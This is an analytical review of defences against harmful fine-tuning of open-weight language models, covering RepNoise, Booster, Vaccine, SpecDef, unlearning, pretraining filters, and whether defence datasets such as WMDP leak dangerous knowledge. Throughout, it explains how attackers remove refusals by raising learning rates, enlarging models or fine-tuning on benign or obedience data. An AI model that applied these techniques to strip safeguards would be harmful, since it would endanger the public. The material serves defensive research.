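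A defence that flattens the harmful loss can look strong at one learning rate and fail at a higher one. Suppose the attacker trains a single parameter w, with harmful loss ½·h·w². Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. With h = 1 and η = 0.1, w shrinks by 10% per step. If the defender lowers h to 0.1, w shrinks by only 1% per step, but the attacker can restore the 10% shrinkage by raising η to 1.

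This picture fits Booster only roughly, because Booster reduces the gradient only near the released parameters. But the picture still shows why a test at one learning rate can be misleading. The attacker can often cancel the slowdown by taking larger steps, even if the defence set closely matches the attack set.

Rosati and colleagues' defence, SpecDef, increases L directly. It rescales some of the model's weights and adds layers that cancel the effect on its answers, so that fine-tuning becomes unstable at any useful learning rate. In the biology test, with SpecDef set high enough, every attacked model broke down within a few steps of the first check, at every learning rate tried.

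SpecDef needs no harmful examples, which removes the problems of coverage and leakage, but it blocks training on everything, including an honest user's data. Rosati and colleagues also prove, under stated assumptions about the network, that an attacker who understands a defence of this kind can restore fast training by making the model larger, a limit that no choice of data can remove. The extra parameters needed could deter a hobbyist but not a government. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, restoring fast training took about 4 to 10 times as many parameters as the defended version had, depending on the defence's strength.

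### Scores from damaged models

Hossain and colleagues limited how much ability a model could lose, which made a large difference to some results. When they chose the most harmful version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without this limit, its accuracy on general questions had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Rosati and colleagues stopped an attack once the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled, and counted the doubling as a success for the defence. In one test of SpecDef with BeaverTails, all three runs passed that point, yet their harmfulness scores averaged 0.238, with a standard deviation of 0.333. Three scores between 0 and 1 can produce those figures only if one is about 0.6. A classifier can therefore rate a model as quite harmful after its general language ability has worsened, though a doubled perplexity doesn't prove that the model's answers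 were nonsense.

Defences can do similar damage before any attack. The released TAR model answered 18% of general questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because TAR often left out the letter of its answer. When another language model graded the answers and ignored their format, TAR's score rose to 24%. This loss of ability may partly explain TAR's lower harmfulness, but TAR also refused more often, with an average refusal score of 0.38 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.10 for the undefended model.

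### Attacks without harmful text

Some fine-tuning data weaken refusals without containing anything a list of harms would include. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1,350 passages from books in the BookCorpus dataset. The undefended Llama 3 chat model then had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the version defended with CRL. This was one of the few cases where a defence helped.

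These scores exaggerate the danger of an ordinary accident, because the search selected the most harmful of 40 training runs. An honest customer would choose settings that made the model good at its new job, but might never check whether it still refuses harmful requests, and could publish a weakened model without noticing.

RSN-Tune was designed to preserve a model's safety through later fine-tuning by strengthening the parts that matter for safety but not for other tasks. Hossain and colleagues tested both their own implementation and the original code, and found no evidence that either improved harmfulness scores after benign fine-tuning.

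Fine-tuning on identity-shifting data, such as Qi and colleagues' obedience examples, is a more deliberate attack. These examples fit no category of harm, and RepNoise prevented only a small part of the damage they did.

Adding some obedience examples to the set might help against close variants, but book passages are harder to cover because they have no common feature to train against. They may also weaken refusals in a different way. Huang and colleagues found that training on harmless sentiment data slightly raised the loss on harmful answers, so a model trained on such data is probably forgetting how to refuse rather than learning to comply. A defence that makes harmful answers hard to learn does little to prevent this forgetting, so a defender worried about honest customers may benefit more from a better refusal set.

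## How many examples are needed, which ones, and what can replace them

A defender chooses how many examples to train against and where they come from, but can't control how fast or how long an attacker trains. Experiments that change only the defender's data give some idea of how much these choices matter.

### The number of examples in RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues normally trained RepNoise on 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails. They repeated the training with smaller samples, then attacked each model with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. The table gives the harmfulness score after each attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

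| Attack | No defence | 1,000 pairs | 2,500 pairs | 5,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate, 1,000 examples | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Lowest rate, 10,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Middle rate, 1,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Middle rate, 10,000 examples | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Highest rate, 1,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
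| Highest rate, 10,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

A defence trained on 1,000 pairs gave little protection except against the mildest attack. With 2,500 pairs it failed only against the strongest attack, and with 5,000 it did about as well as with 10,000. One score, 0.4, doesn't fit the ones around it and may be a misprint.

The bottom row is weak evidence about how many pairs are enough. RepNoise is so sensitive to the random seed that the failure with 2,500 pairs could be bad luck.

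The smaller samples probably also meant less training. RepNoise normally goes through its examples once, so a model defended with 1,000 pairs would get a tenth of the usual updates. Repeating the examples may not fix this, because a second pass through the 10,000 pairs raised the score after the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.78. To separate the value of new examples from that of more training, researchers would have to compare sample sizes at the same number of updates.

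### Choosing among refusals

Some examples may also be worth more than others. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, describe a way to pick the most useful part of a refusal set. The selected examples are harmful questions with safe answers, but the selection itself requires 200 harmful answers. (One paragraph of the paper describes the selected data as having harmful answers, which contradicts the rest of it.)

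Pharmacist gives each refusal a weight γᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. It then adjusts them to minimise

f(θ′ − α·∇h(θ′)), where θ′ = θ₀ − η·Σγᵢ∇gᵢ(θ₀)

Here gᵢ is the loss on refusal i, h is the loss on the 200 harmful answers, and f is the loss on 200 safe answers to the same questions. The starting parameters θ₀ come from 200 steps of training on the whole refusal set. The computer then repeats four steps:

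1. It draws a batch of refusals and takes one training step on them, counting each according to its weight. This gives θ′.
2. It takes a small step of harmful training from θ′, as Booster does.
3. It measures how far the model is from giving the safe answers, and changes the weights to reduce that loss.
4. It returns the model to θ₀ and draws another batch.

After 20 passes through the refusal set, the defender keeps the examples with the highest weights and trains a model on them. Updating the weights exactly would require second derivatives, so Liu and colleagues approximate the update. With this approximation, a refusal gains weight when its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of f after the harmful step. Pharmacist therefore gives more weight to refusals that would do the most to repair the damage from that step.

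In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues chose 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails refusals and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on them. The attacker then fine-tuned the model on 900 mathematics problems and 100 harmful BeaverTails pairs. The table gives the percentage of answers that a moderation model judged harmful. RepNoise and Booster also trained on harmful answers, which Pharmacist did not select.

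| Training method | All refusals | 5,000 at random | 5,000 from Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 62.5 | 65.1 | 61.3 |
| RepNoise | 67.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| Booster | 61.4 | 65.1 | 63.4 |
| Vaccine | 52.0 | 57.3 | 53.8 |
| T-Vaccine | 54.6 | 52.4 | 51.3 |

Pharmacist beat random selection with every method, by 1.1 to 3.8 points, but it did worse than the full set with Booster and Vaccine. Liu and colleagues also tested ordinary refusal training on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Averaged over the three models, 60.0% of answers were harmful with Pharmacist, 63.5% with random selection and 59.0% with the full set of refusals. Pharmacist still did better than random selection when Liu and colleagues varied the harmful share of the upload from zero to 30% and when they replaced the mathematics with two text-classification tasks.

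These gains are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the result depends heavily on α, the size of the simulated harmful step. At their chosen value of 0.1, 61.3% of answers were harmful. At 0.01 and 0.5, the rates were 65.6% and 65.9%, slightly worse than random selection. When the number of harmful answers used for scoring varied from 5 to 500, the rate ranged from 61.3% to 63.8% with no clear trend.

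Selection took 3.87 hours and saved about 1.7 hours of training, so a defender would have to reuse the selected set on at least three models to save time. Liu and colleagues suggest reusing the set, but they tested each set only on the model used to select it.

Changing the refusal set made a much bigger difference than selecting examples within one. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with RepNoise-Refusal, a set of 5,018 refusals from earlier work on immunisation. After ordinary training on the whole set, followed by the same attack, 19.1% of answers were harmful, compared with 62.5% for the BeaverTails refusals. When the customer's upload was entirely harmless, the figures were 2.3% and 57.5%. The BeaverTails set was more than twice as large, so its safe answers were probably poor training material. RepNoise-Refusal's advantage shrank as the attack became stronger, and with 30%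 harmful data the figures were 54.0% and 65.1%.

### When 5% of the data is enough

Research on unlearning seems to show that a defender needs far fewer examples. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge from a model using only a small part of the forget set, the text a developer wants the model to forget. They tested mainly on WMDP, which contains multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological and cyber weapons, and articles on the same subjects for use in unlearning.

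RMU, one of the two methods used, pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction, much as RepNoise pushes them towards noise. The other, NPO, treats the text as an example of what the model should not write. Before unlearning, the model answered 64.7% of the biology questions correctly. RMU lowered this to 30.5% with the full forget set and 28.0% with a random 5% of it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. General knowledge scores were within a point of each other. NPO also did nearly as well with 5% as with the full set.

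Using only part of the forget set reduces the text needed but not the computation. RMU normally goes through the forget set once, but it needed more than 70 passes when it had only 1% of the set. More elaborate ways of choosing the 5%, such as ranking articles by the size of their gradients, were no better than random selection after accounting for variation between runs.

This could be because the articles repeat each other so much that a few contain nearly everything the method needs, which fits the earlier toy calculation, where near-copies add no protection. It could also be because the questions are too easy a test of whether knowledge is gone. Pal and colleagues provide evidence for this second explanation. They had a language model extract keywords from the small subset and trained against those words alone, which achieved most of the same drop in accuracy. When they gave the resulting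 model the beginning of a passage about using viruses to deliver vaccines, it continued with a string of "were" and "and". The model seems to have learned to produce nonsense when certain words appear, which lowers its test score without necessarily removing any facts.

In another test, an attack with specially chosen prompts recovered about as much knowledge whether unlearning had used all the articles or 5% of them. Under fine-tuning, the attack that matters here, models unlearned with less text in some cases recovered the knowledge faster, even though the fine-tuning data were 600 harmless mathematics problems or news stories. Pal and colleagues suggest that later training can overpower unlearning when it uses more examples. Their results show that 5% is enough to pass this test, but because they did not fine-tune on hazardous text, they provide little evidence of how much a defence against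 harmful fine-tuning needs.

### Synthetic answers

A defender who lacks harmful answers can have a model write them. This is already common. Alpaca-7B, for example, wrote the answers in BeaverTails. It saves labour and lets the defender cover topics and languages for which nobody has collected examples, but it doesn't make the material safe. A working answer about a poison is as hazardous from a model as from an expert, and a model too weak to write one will leave the defence set without the details an attacker would use.

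Deliberately false answers would be safer to keep. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried something similar with text about biological threats, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the WMDP biology articles in two ways. One version contained errors a non-expert would not notice, and the other changed the text drastically and filled it with school-level cell biology. The researchers mixed these articles into the last stage of a model's original training, hoping that false beliefs would make the true facts harder to learn later.

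O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing improvement from training on false articles over leaving the subject out, although the models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material during an attack. The false articles often raised scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the articles made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that the errors were inconsistent from one article to the next because each was rewritten separately.

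This experiment taught the model to write false text, whereas RepNoise, TAR and Booster train it to resist writing harmful text, so the result doesn't rule out using false answers as a defence set. But it does show that a model can learn something useful about a subject from text that is wrong in every important detail.

### Proxy data from neighbouring fields

Proxy data are less dangerous texts on related subjects, such as the biology passages that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. They limit what a leaked set would reveal, and the defender can often get them from published research. Their value depends on whether a model that resists learning the proxy also resists learning the hazardous subject. The TAR results can't show whether it does, because the attacks and the test questions also used proxy material.

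A newer experiment, in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), gives a rough measure of how far suppression spreads to a neighbouring field. Glarou and Jaggi trained four language models from scratch, with 113 million to 1 billion parameters, and treated medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. They then measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers to questions in medicine and in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

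Subtracting the effect of the removal alone leaves the effect of training against medical text. In the smallest model, this training raised the loss on medical answers by 2.55 and on biology answers by 0.52, about 20% as much. The biology increase was 15% and 9% of the medical increase in the two middle-sized models, and 5% in the largest.

Glarou and Jaggi wanted their models to retain biology, and the models kept learning from biology text throughout. They also used a weaker setting for the largest model. A defender who uses biology examples to protect against knowledge of biological weapons instead wants the effect to spread between the two subjects, and would have reason to worry if larger models separate neighbouring subjects more cleanly. These losses were measured before any attack, so resistance to fine-tuning could spread differently.

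### Refusals alone

Vaccine, which trains only on refusals, starts from the idea that harmful fine-tuning undoes them by shifting the model's activations. At each step, the computer runs a batch of refusals through the model and finds the gradient g of the loss with respect to the output of each attention layer, a part of the model that combines information from different words. It then adds

δ = ρ·g / ‖g‖

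to that output, and trains the model to give the refusal anyway. The shift δ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and ρ sets its size. T-Vaccine shifts only the layers that matter most for safety, which takes less memory.

Rosati and colleagues found that Vaccine gave little protection to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. After their mildest attack, which used 1,000 harmful examples, the model scored 0.28 with Vaccine and 0.47 with no defence (higher is worse). With 10,000 examples at the same learning rate, it scored 0.73 with Vaccine, essentially the same as with no defence. Ordinary training on 10,000 extra refusals was worse than no defence against the mildest attack, with a score of 0.75.

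Vaccine looks better in the weaker attack that Liu and colleagues used, which had only 100 harmful examples. With the full refusal set, models trained with Vaccine gave harmful answers 52.0% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Booster and 67.1% for RepNoise, even though the latter two methods also trained on harmful answers. Members of the team had developed Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster, and they used RepNoise's published settings although it needs careful tuning for each model. The comparison still suggests that harmful answers are not always worth collecting for a fine-tuning service that expects little harmful data.

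*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* tests whether Vaccine and Booster work better together. Its description of the defender mentions only refusals, but the combined method, VaccineBooster, also trains on 1,000 harmful examples. Of the three versions tested, only Vaccine alone does not use them. All three train on 5,000 refusals, and the attack consists of 500 harmful pairs.

| Method | Harmful answers in the defence set | Refusals after attack | Moderation score after attack |
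|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | None | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 1,000 | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 1,000 | 20% | 0.315 |

A lower moderation score means safer content. The combined method produced the safest answers and Booster kept the most refusals, but the test compared one run of each method on only ten questions, so the difference between 50% and 20% is three questions. In a second run with identical settings, VaccineBooster refused 40% of the time. The test also had no undefended model for comparison, so the results can't show how much protection the refusals gave on their own.

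Training on refusals can cover subjects for which the defender has no answers, because it only has to teach the model to recognise the question. Its main weakness is that it leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place. After training with Vaccine, for example, a model that knew how to make a weapon still does, and an attacker who gets past the refusals can use that knowledge.

### Filtering the pretraining text

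A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review, cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Filtering requires no set of harmful questions and answers, but the developer must be able to recognise what to remove.

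O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining documents in two stages. They first used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 WMDP biology documents and made a blocklist from them. Pretraining documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in without further checks. A smaller model then classified the rest. They had trained it on 198,184 documents, including biology texts labelled by experts, to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main language model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms.

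In one study, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, then attacked them with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens from the WMDP biology articles. The filtered models resisted this attack far better than models protected by circuit breaking, and scores outside biology did not noticeably fall. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

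The attacks all used one learning rate, so they were less demanding than the searches in *TamperBench*. The attack text also came from the collection that supplied the blocklist. This overlap matters less than it would for RepNoise, because the model never trained against those articles, but the filter could still miss hazardous text that uses other terms or another language.

A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the passages defeated every defence the researchers tried. They point out that a person who can find the right passage gains less from the model.

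*DETER* suggests that a narrower kind of recovery can be very quick. After filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical research papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The attacker used the learning rate that worked fastest. This doesn't contradict the *Deep Ignorance* result, because the models, subjects and filters differ, and a model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its style and vocabulary before it knows many facts. But it does raise the question of what filtering stops a model from learning.

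With the added training against removed documents, the same recovery took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and loss on general text hardly changed. The advantage over filtering was only threefold in the smallest model, so it may grow with model size. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the model. The developer must also keep the removed documents for this training, which makes them a defence set with the usual coverage problems.

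Unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so filtering whole documents also removes useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens instead. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, overcoming a filter of this kind took 0.23 million tokens, about twice as many as overcoming a document filter.

Filtering works best for harms that depend on specialised facts. It would be hard to remove everything a model needs to write an insult or a threatening letter. Developers' filters may also be less specific than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data but leaves detection of individual harms to future work.

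### The substitutes compared

The exposure column is a judgement based on the kind of text involved. "Not researched" marks points that this comparison does not cover, though studies on them may exist.

| Substitute | Harmful text needed | Breadth of protection shown | Exposure risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers | Harmful questions and model-written answers | RepNoise resisted withheld BeaverTails topics but failed on HEx-PHI; sets written specially for defence: not researched | High if the answers work, low if they don't |
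| Proxy data | Text from a neighbouring field | TAR resisted attacks within the proxy field; protection of the hazardous subject itself: not researched | Lower than for hazardous text |
| Refusals alone | Harmful questions, no answers | Some protection against small BeaverTails attacks, little against large ones; other attack datasets: not researched | Low for the set, but the model keeps its knowledge |
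| Filtering | Examples for building the filter, none in the model's training | Strong for biology proxy knowledge, but not when the prompt supplies the facts; other kinds of harm: not researched | Low for the model; the filter's examples and removed text need protection |
| Filtering plus training against removed text | The removed documents | Slower recovery of medical text; hazardous subjects: not researched | Higher than for filtering alone, because the developer must keep the documents |

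## Whether the data or the trained model gives away dangerous knowledge

A defence set can leak directly, if the defender publishes it, shares it too widely or has it stolen, or through the model trained on it. Secure storage protects only against theft, so the set can still leak through the model if the developer releases the weights.

### What leaked data add

Marginal uplift is what an attacker gains from a dataset beyond what public material already offers. Let B stand for everything public, including existing open-weight models, and S for the defence set. Then

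uplift = P(success with B and S) − P(success with B alone)

where P is the probability that the attacker brings about the harm in question.

Someone who wants to write racist insults can do so without help, so even a very offensive dataset of insults has an uplift of about zero. Illegal advice may add nothing either. The BeaverTails answer about stealing from a grocery store describes a crime, but most thieves would already have thought of distracting the staff. A correct answer about laboratory technique can be legal and read like a textbook, yet get an untrained person past a step where they would otherwise fail. Suppose it raised their chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 (invented figures). The uplift would be only 0.004, but it would be far more serious than a large uplift in shoplifting because of the number of people who might die.

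The uplift also depends on whether the attacker reads the set or trains a model on it. A leaked set barely helps an attacker remove refusals, because Gong and colleagues removed most of Llama 2's with 10 examples on one topic, and anyone can write 10 examples. A set helps an attacker teach a model facts only if those facts are correct, unknown to the model and unavailable in public text.

A collection can add to the danger even if every item in it is public, because someone has already found the items and thrown out the useless ones. This helps a beginner, who can't tell good instructions from bad, more than it helps an expert.

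### WMDP's questions and texts

WMDP, the source of the biology questions and articles in several of the experiments above, is an attempt to publish data about weapons without giving attackers much help. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers kept their own tests of dangerous knowledge private, which limited outside research, but that a public list of dangerous facts would help attackers. The paper therefore divides knowledge into three levels, from least to most hazardous: general science, which a model should keep; expert knowledge; and things like weapon recipes. WMDP's questions come from the middle level.

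Specialists worked out how an attacker might proceed in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They then wrote multiple-choice questions on knowledge that comes before the hazardous step, lies close to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The first release had 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry, and cost more than $200,000, or about $48 a question. Expert-written examples for a defence set would probably cost more, because they also need full answers.

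The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then judged each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export controls. The biology review removed 122 questions, equal to 8% of the number published.

Li, Pan and colleagues kept those 122 questions as a private test. Two models scored about as well on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. Training on the less dangerous material had therefore also suppressed more dangerous knowledge, which the TAR experiments with proxy data could not show. But both sets of questions came from the same project and relied on the same assumptions about how an attack would unfold, and the comparison did not include a fine-tuning attack. When Li, Pan and colleagues did fine-tune an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its cybersecurity score recovered.

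WMDP's biology texts are the published papers from which the experts wrote their questions. Researchers can request them through a form from SecureBio, a non-profit that helped build WMDP. They must give their affiliations, list everyone who may see the texts and agree not to pass them on without permission. Since the papers are already published, the form mainly limits who can find out which ones were selected.

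The cybersecurity texts come from GitHub, a code-sharing site. A language model rated each passage for practical detail about offensive hacking, and the team kept only those that scored at least 9 out of 10. Every passage was public, but the filter selected the ones most useful to an attacker.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and compared the result with models already available.

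Their attacks relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. For biology, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They also trained it to search the web and on biology data, including the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, several of OpenAI's internal datasets, and laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors for gpt-oss to find.

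The attacked version of gpt-oss improved substantially on several biology tests. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower than o3 on the other internal tests. On four other tests, run with SecureBio, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than the existing open-weight model DeepSeek R1, with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, and released it.

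These results measure the uplift from the trained model, and the uplift from the biology data alone is harder to isolate. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and to the model no longer refusing requests. To isolate the data's effect, they would have needed another copy of gpt-oss with the same training in compliance and browsing but no biology data. The difference between the two copies' scores would estimate how much the data helps an attacker who trains on it.

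The cybersecurity attack comes closer to this comparison. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time, so any large gain would have come mostly from training on 264 hacking-competition problems. The gain on professional-level problems was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues found that the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or misusing tools, which more hacking data would not necessarily fix.

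A better dataset might have made gpt-oss more capable of harm. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as small and incomplete. For instance, the sets include no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. But they think some of the biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, and a finished set could spare an attacker that work. On the other hand, they did no harmful fine-tuning on the competing open models, so the comparison may overstate how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them.

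Marginal uplift also depends on when it is measured. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming responsible. The risk from datasets could build up in the same way, because each published set becomes part of the public material against which people judge the next.

### Publishing, restricting or withholding a set

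The publisher of a defence set can't control whether attackers or defenders use it. WMDP was meant for measuring and removing dangerous knowledge, but OpenAI trained on its questions to increase that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with WMDP's biology articles, while *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's texts as material for a model to forget. BeaverTails has supplied examples for both defence sets and attack sets. An attacker who can read the defence set can also see which topics and styles it lacks and choose examples from those.

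There is still a strong case for publication, because outsiders can repeat an experiment and find mistakes in the data. A copy of WMDP's project notes on Ecosyste.ms records two corrections within about seven weeks of release. An outside reader noticed a fault in how the answers to the cybersecurity questions were shuffled. After comments from staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the team also removed biology questions with too little potential for misuse. The same revision dropped some overlong cybersecurity questions and left 3,668 of the original 4,157 questions in the set. Public access to the texts also let Pal and colleagues discover that 5% of them was enough to pass the usual test. When a set provides almost no uplift, keeping it secret loses these benefits without protecting anyone.

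A publisher who restricts access can keep many of the same benefits, since the people who will repeat an experiment are few enough to identify. Restrictions keep the material away from casual readers and from programs that collect web text for training models. They also leave a record of who received it, which may make people more careful. But a form like SecureBio's won't stop a determined liar unless someone checks the answers, and a single leak can make the restriction pointless. Holding back part of a set may not help much either. HEx-PHI has no answers, for example, but Rosati and colleagues generated some with a model they had already attacked.

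The argument for withholding everything about the most dangerous material is that nobody can take back a leaked fact. Outsiders can still test the defended model with their own attack data, which is usually more informative than repeating the defender's test. OpenAI similarly kept the attacked versions of gpt-oss private, described its methods only in general terms and brought in SecureBio for some of the tests. But when a defence fails, outsiders can't tell whether the set lacked the right examples or the method was weak. Small research groups also can't build on the withheld data.

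A developer can set different access rules for different parts of a set. The WMDP team published most of its questions, restricted some of the biology texts and kept 122 questions private. This makes sense if the most restricted parts give the most uplift, though nobody can measure that exactly. If the law forbids anyone to possess the material, a developer can't legally build a set to release.

### Graded access to biological data

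In 2025, more than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed controls on data that could help AI systems design biological weapons. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports the endorsement as support for a specific framework. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes it more broadly as support for data controls, and proposes its own framework with five Biosecurity Data Levels.

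Nearly all biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 covers the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Level 2 covers traits such as which species an animal virus can infect. Levels 3 and 4 cover viruses that infect humans, including how they spread and evade immunity. Level 4 is reserved for variants in which those traits are stronger than in known natural strains.

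There is some evidence that such data make a model more capable. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's colleagues fine-tuned it on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting other such sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This experiment isolates the effect of domain data better than OpenAI's biology test does, but Evo 2 is not a language model, and better predictions are far from enough to make a weapon.

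Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may need revision. They assume that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence, yet some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and reproduce.

For the most sensitive data, they propose trusted research environments, where approved researchers send their programs to the data and only checked results leave. The rules would also forbid taking the weights of a model trained on high-hazard material out of the environment. A developer could then train a defence against such material inside the environment but could not publish the defended weights, as an open-weight release requires. To justify an exception, the developer would have to show that the weights don't reveal the data.

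Some of the less restrictive tools they suggest would also work for a defence set that a developer shares with a few partners. Hidden identifiers could help trace a leaked copy, though they are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. Access logs and download limits would make bulk theft easier to notice. Decoy records, which no honest user has a reason to open, could reveal an intruder.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), would control access to the AI tools according to their risk and check who their users are. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues for managed access partly on economic grounds, because American biological data are scattered across systems that don't work together.

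How much data to restrict remains unsettled. Jaime Yassif of NTI asks whether it is enough to control data on human pathogens or whether the rules must cover more. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the concern that the five-level scheme could also slow legitimate research in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help once officials recognise the outbreak, but researchers might lose time before then.

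### Nuclear content without the secrets

Classified information is even harder to share. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes one way around this, which Axios also covered in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025). Staff from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish conversations about building weapons from those about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.

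Anthropic turned the list into a classifier for conversations. To test it, the company generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and sent the classifier's results to the NNSA to check. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process. This approach did not require the government to reveal its secrets or Anthropic to hand over its users' conversations.

In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms out of 80 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. In real use, where almost all conversations are harmless, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of events in the Middle East. A second system that analysed related conversations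 together correctly classified them as harmless.

This approach would help a developer write the questions for a refusal set, but RepNoise, TAR and Booster also need harmful answers, which could contain the secrets. A government laboratory might instead attack a defended model on its own premises and report only how well the defence held. Even that report might need checking before publication, as the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, an industry project, releases material only after experts have reviewed it.

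### What an open model repeats

A defence set stays secret only if the model trained on it doesn't repeat it. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that open-weight models repeat examples from post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. To check for copying, they used models with published training data. They had the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 generate a million texts, then searched 939,000 of its training examples for the closest match to each.

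The amount of copying found depended on how a match was defined. Comparing the characters in each text found almost none, while comparing their meanings found at least 10 times as many matches. The second method used a model that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a mathematics problem and its explanation but changed four of the five answer options. The two versions scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but only 0.699 for similarity of characters, where 0.9 is a common threshold for a copy.

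A few changed numbers could decide whether harmful technical instructions work. A test that compares meaning might therefore count an unusable recipe as a leak, while one that compares characters would miss a working recipe in different words. A test for dangerous leaks has to check the details that determine whether the instructions work, including the numbers.

Barbero and colleagues collected about 930,000 of the repeated examples and used them to train the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. On most of eight tests, it did about as well as a version trained on the original data, although its instruction-following score fell from 66% to 50%. Another model, Gemini 2.5, had first filtered and processed the examples, so some of their quality may have come from that processing.

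Developers train refusals in much the same way, so a released model might repeat questions from its refusal set. The answers would be harmless, but the questions could show an attacker which requests the developer had thought of.

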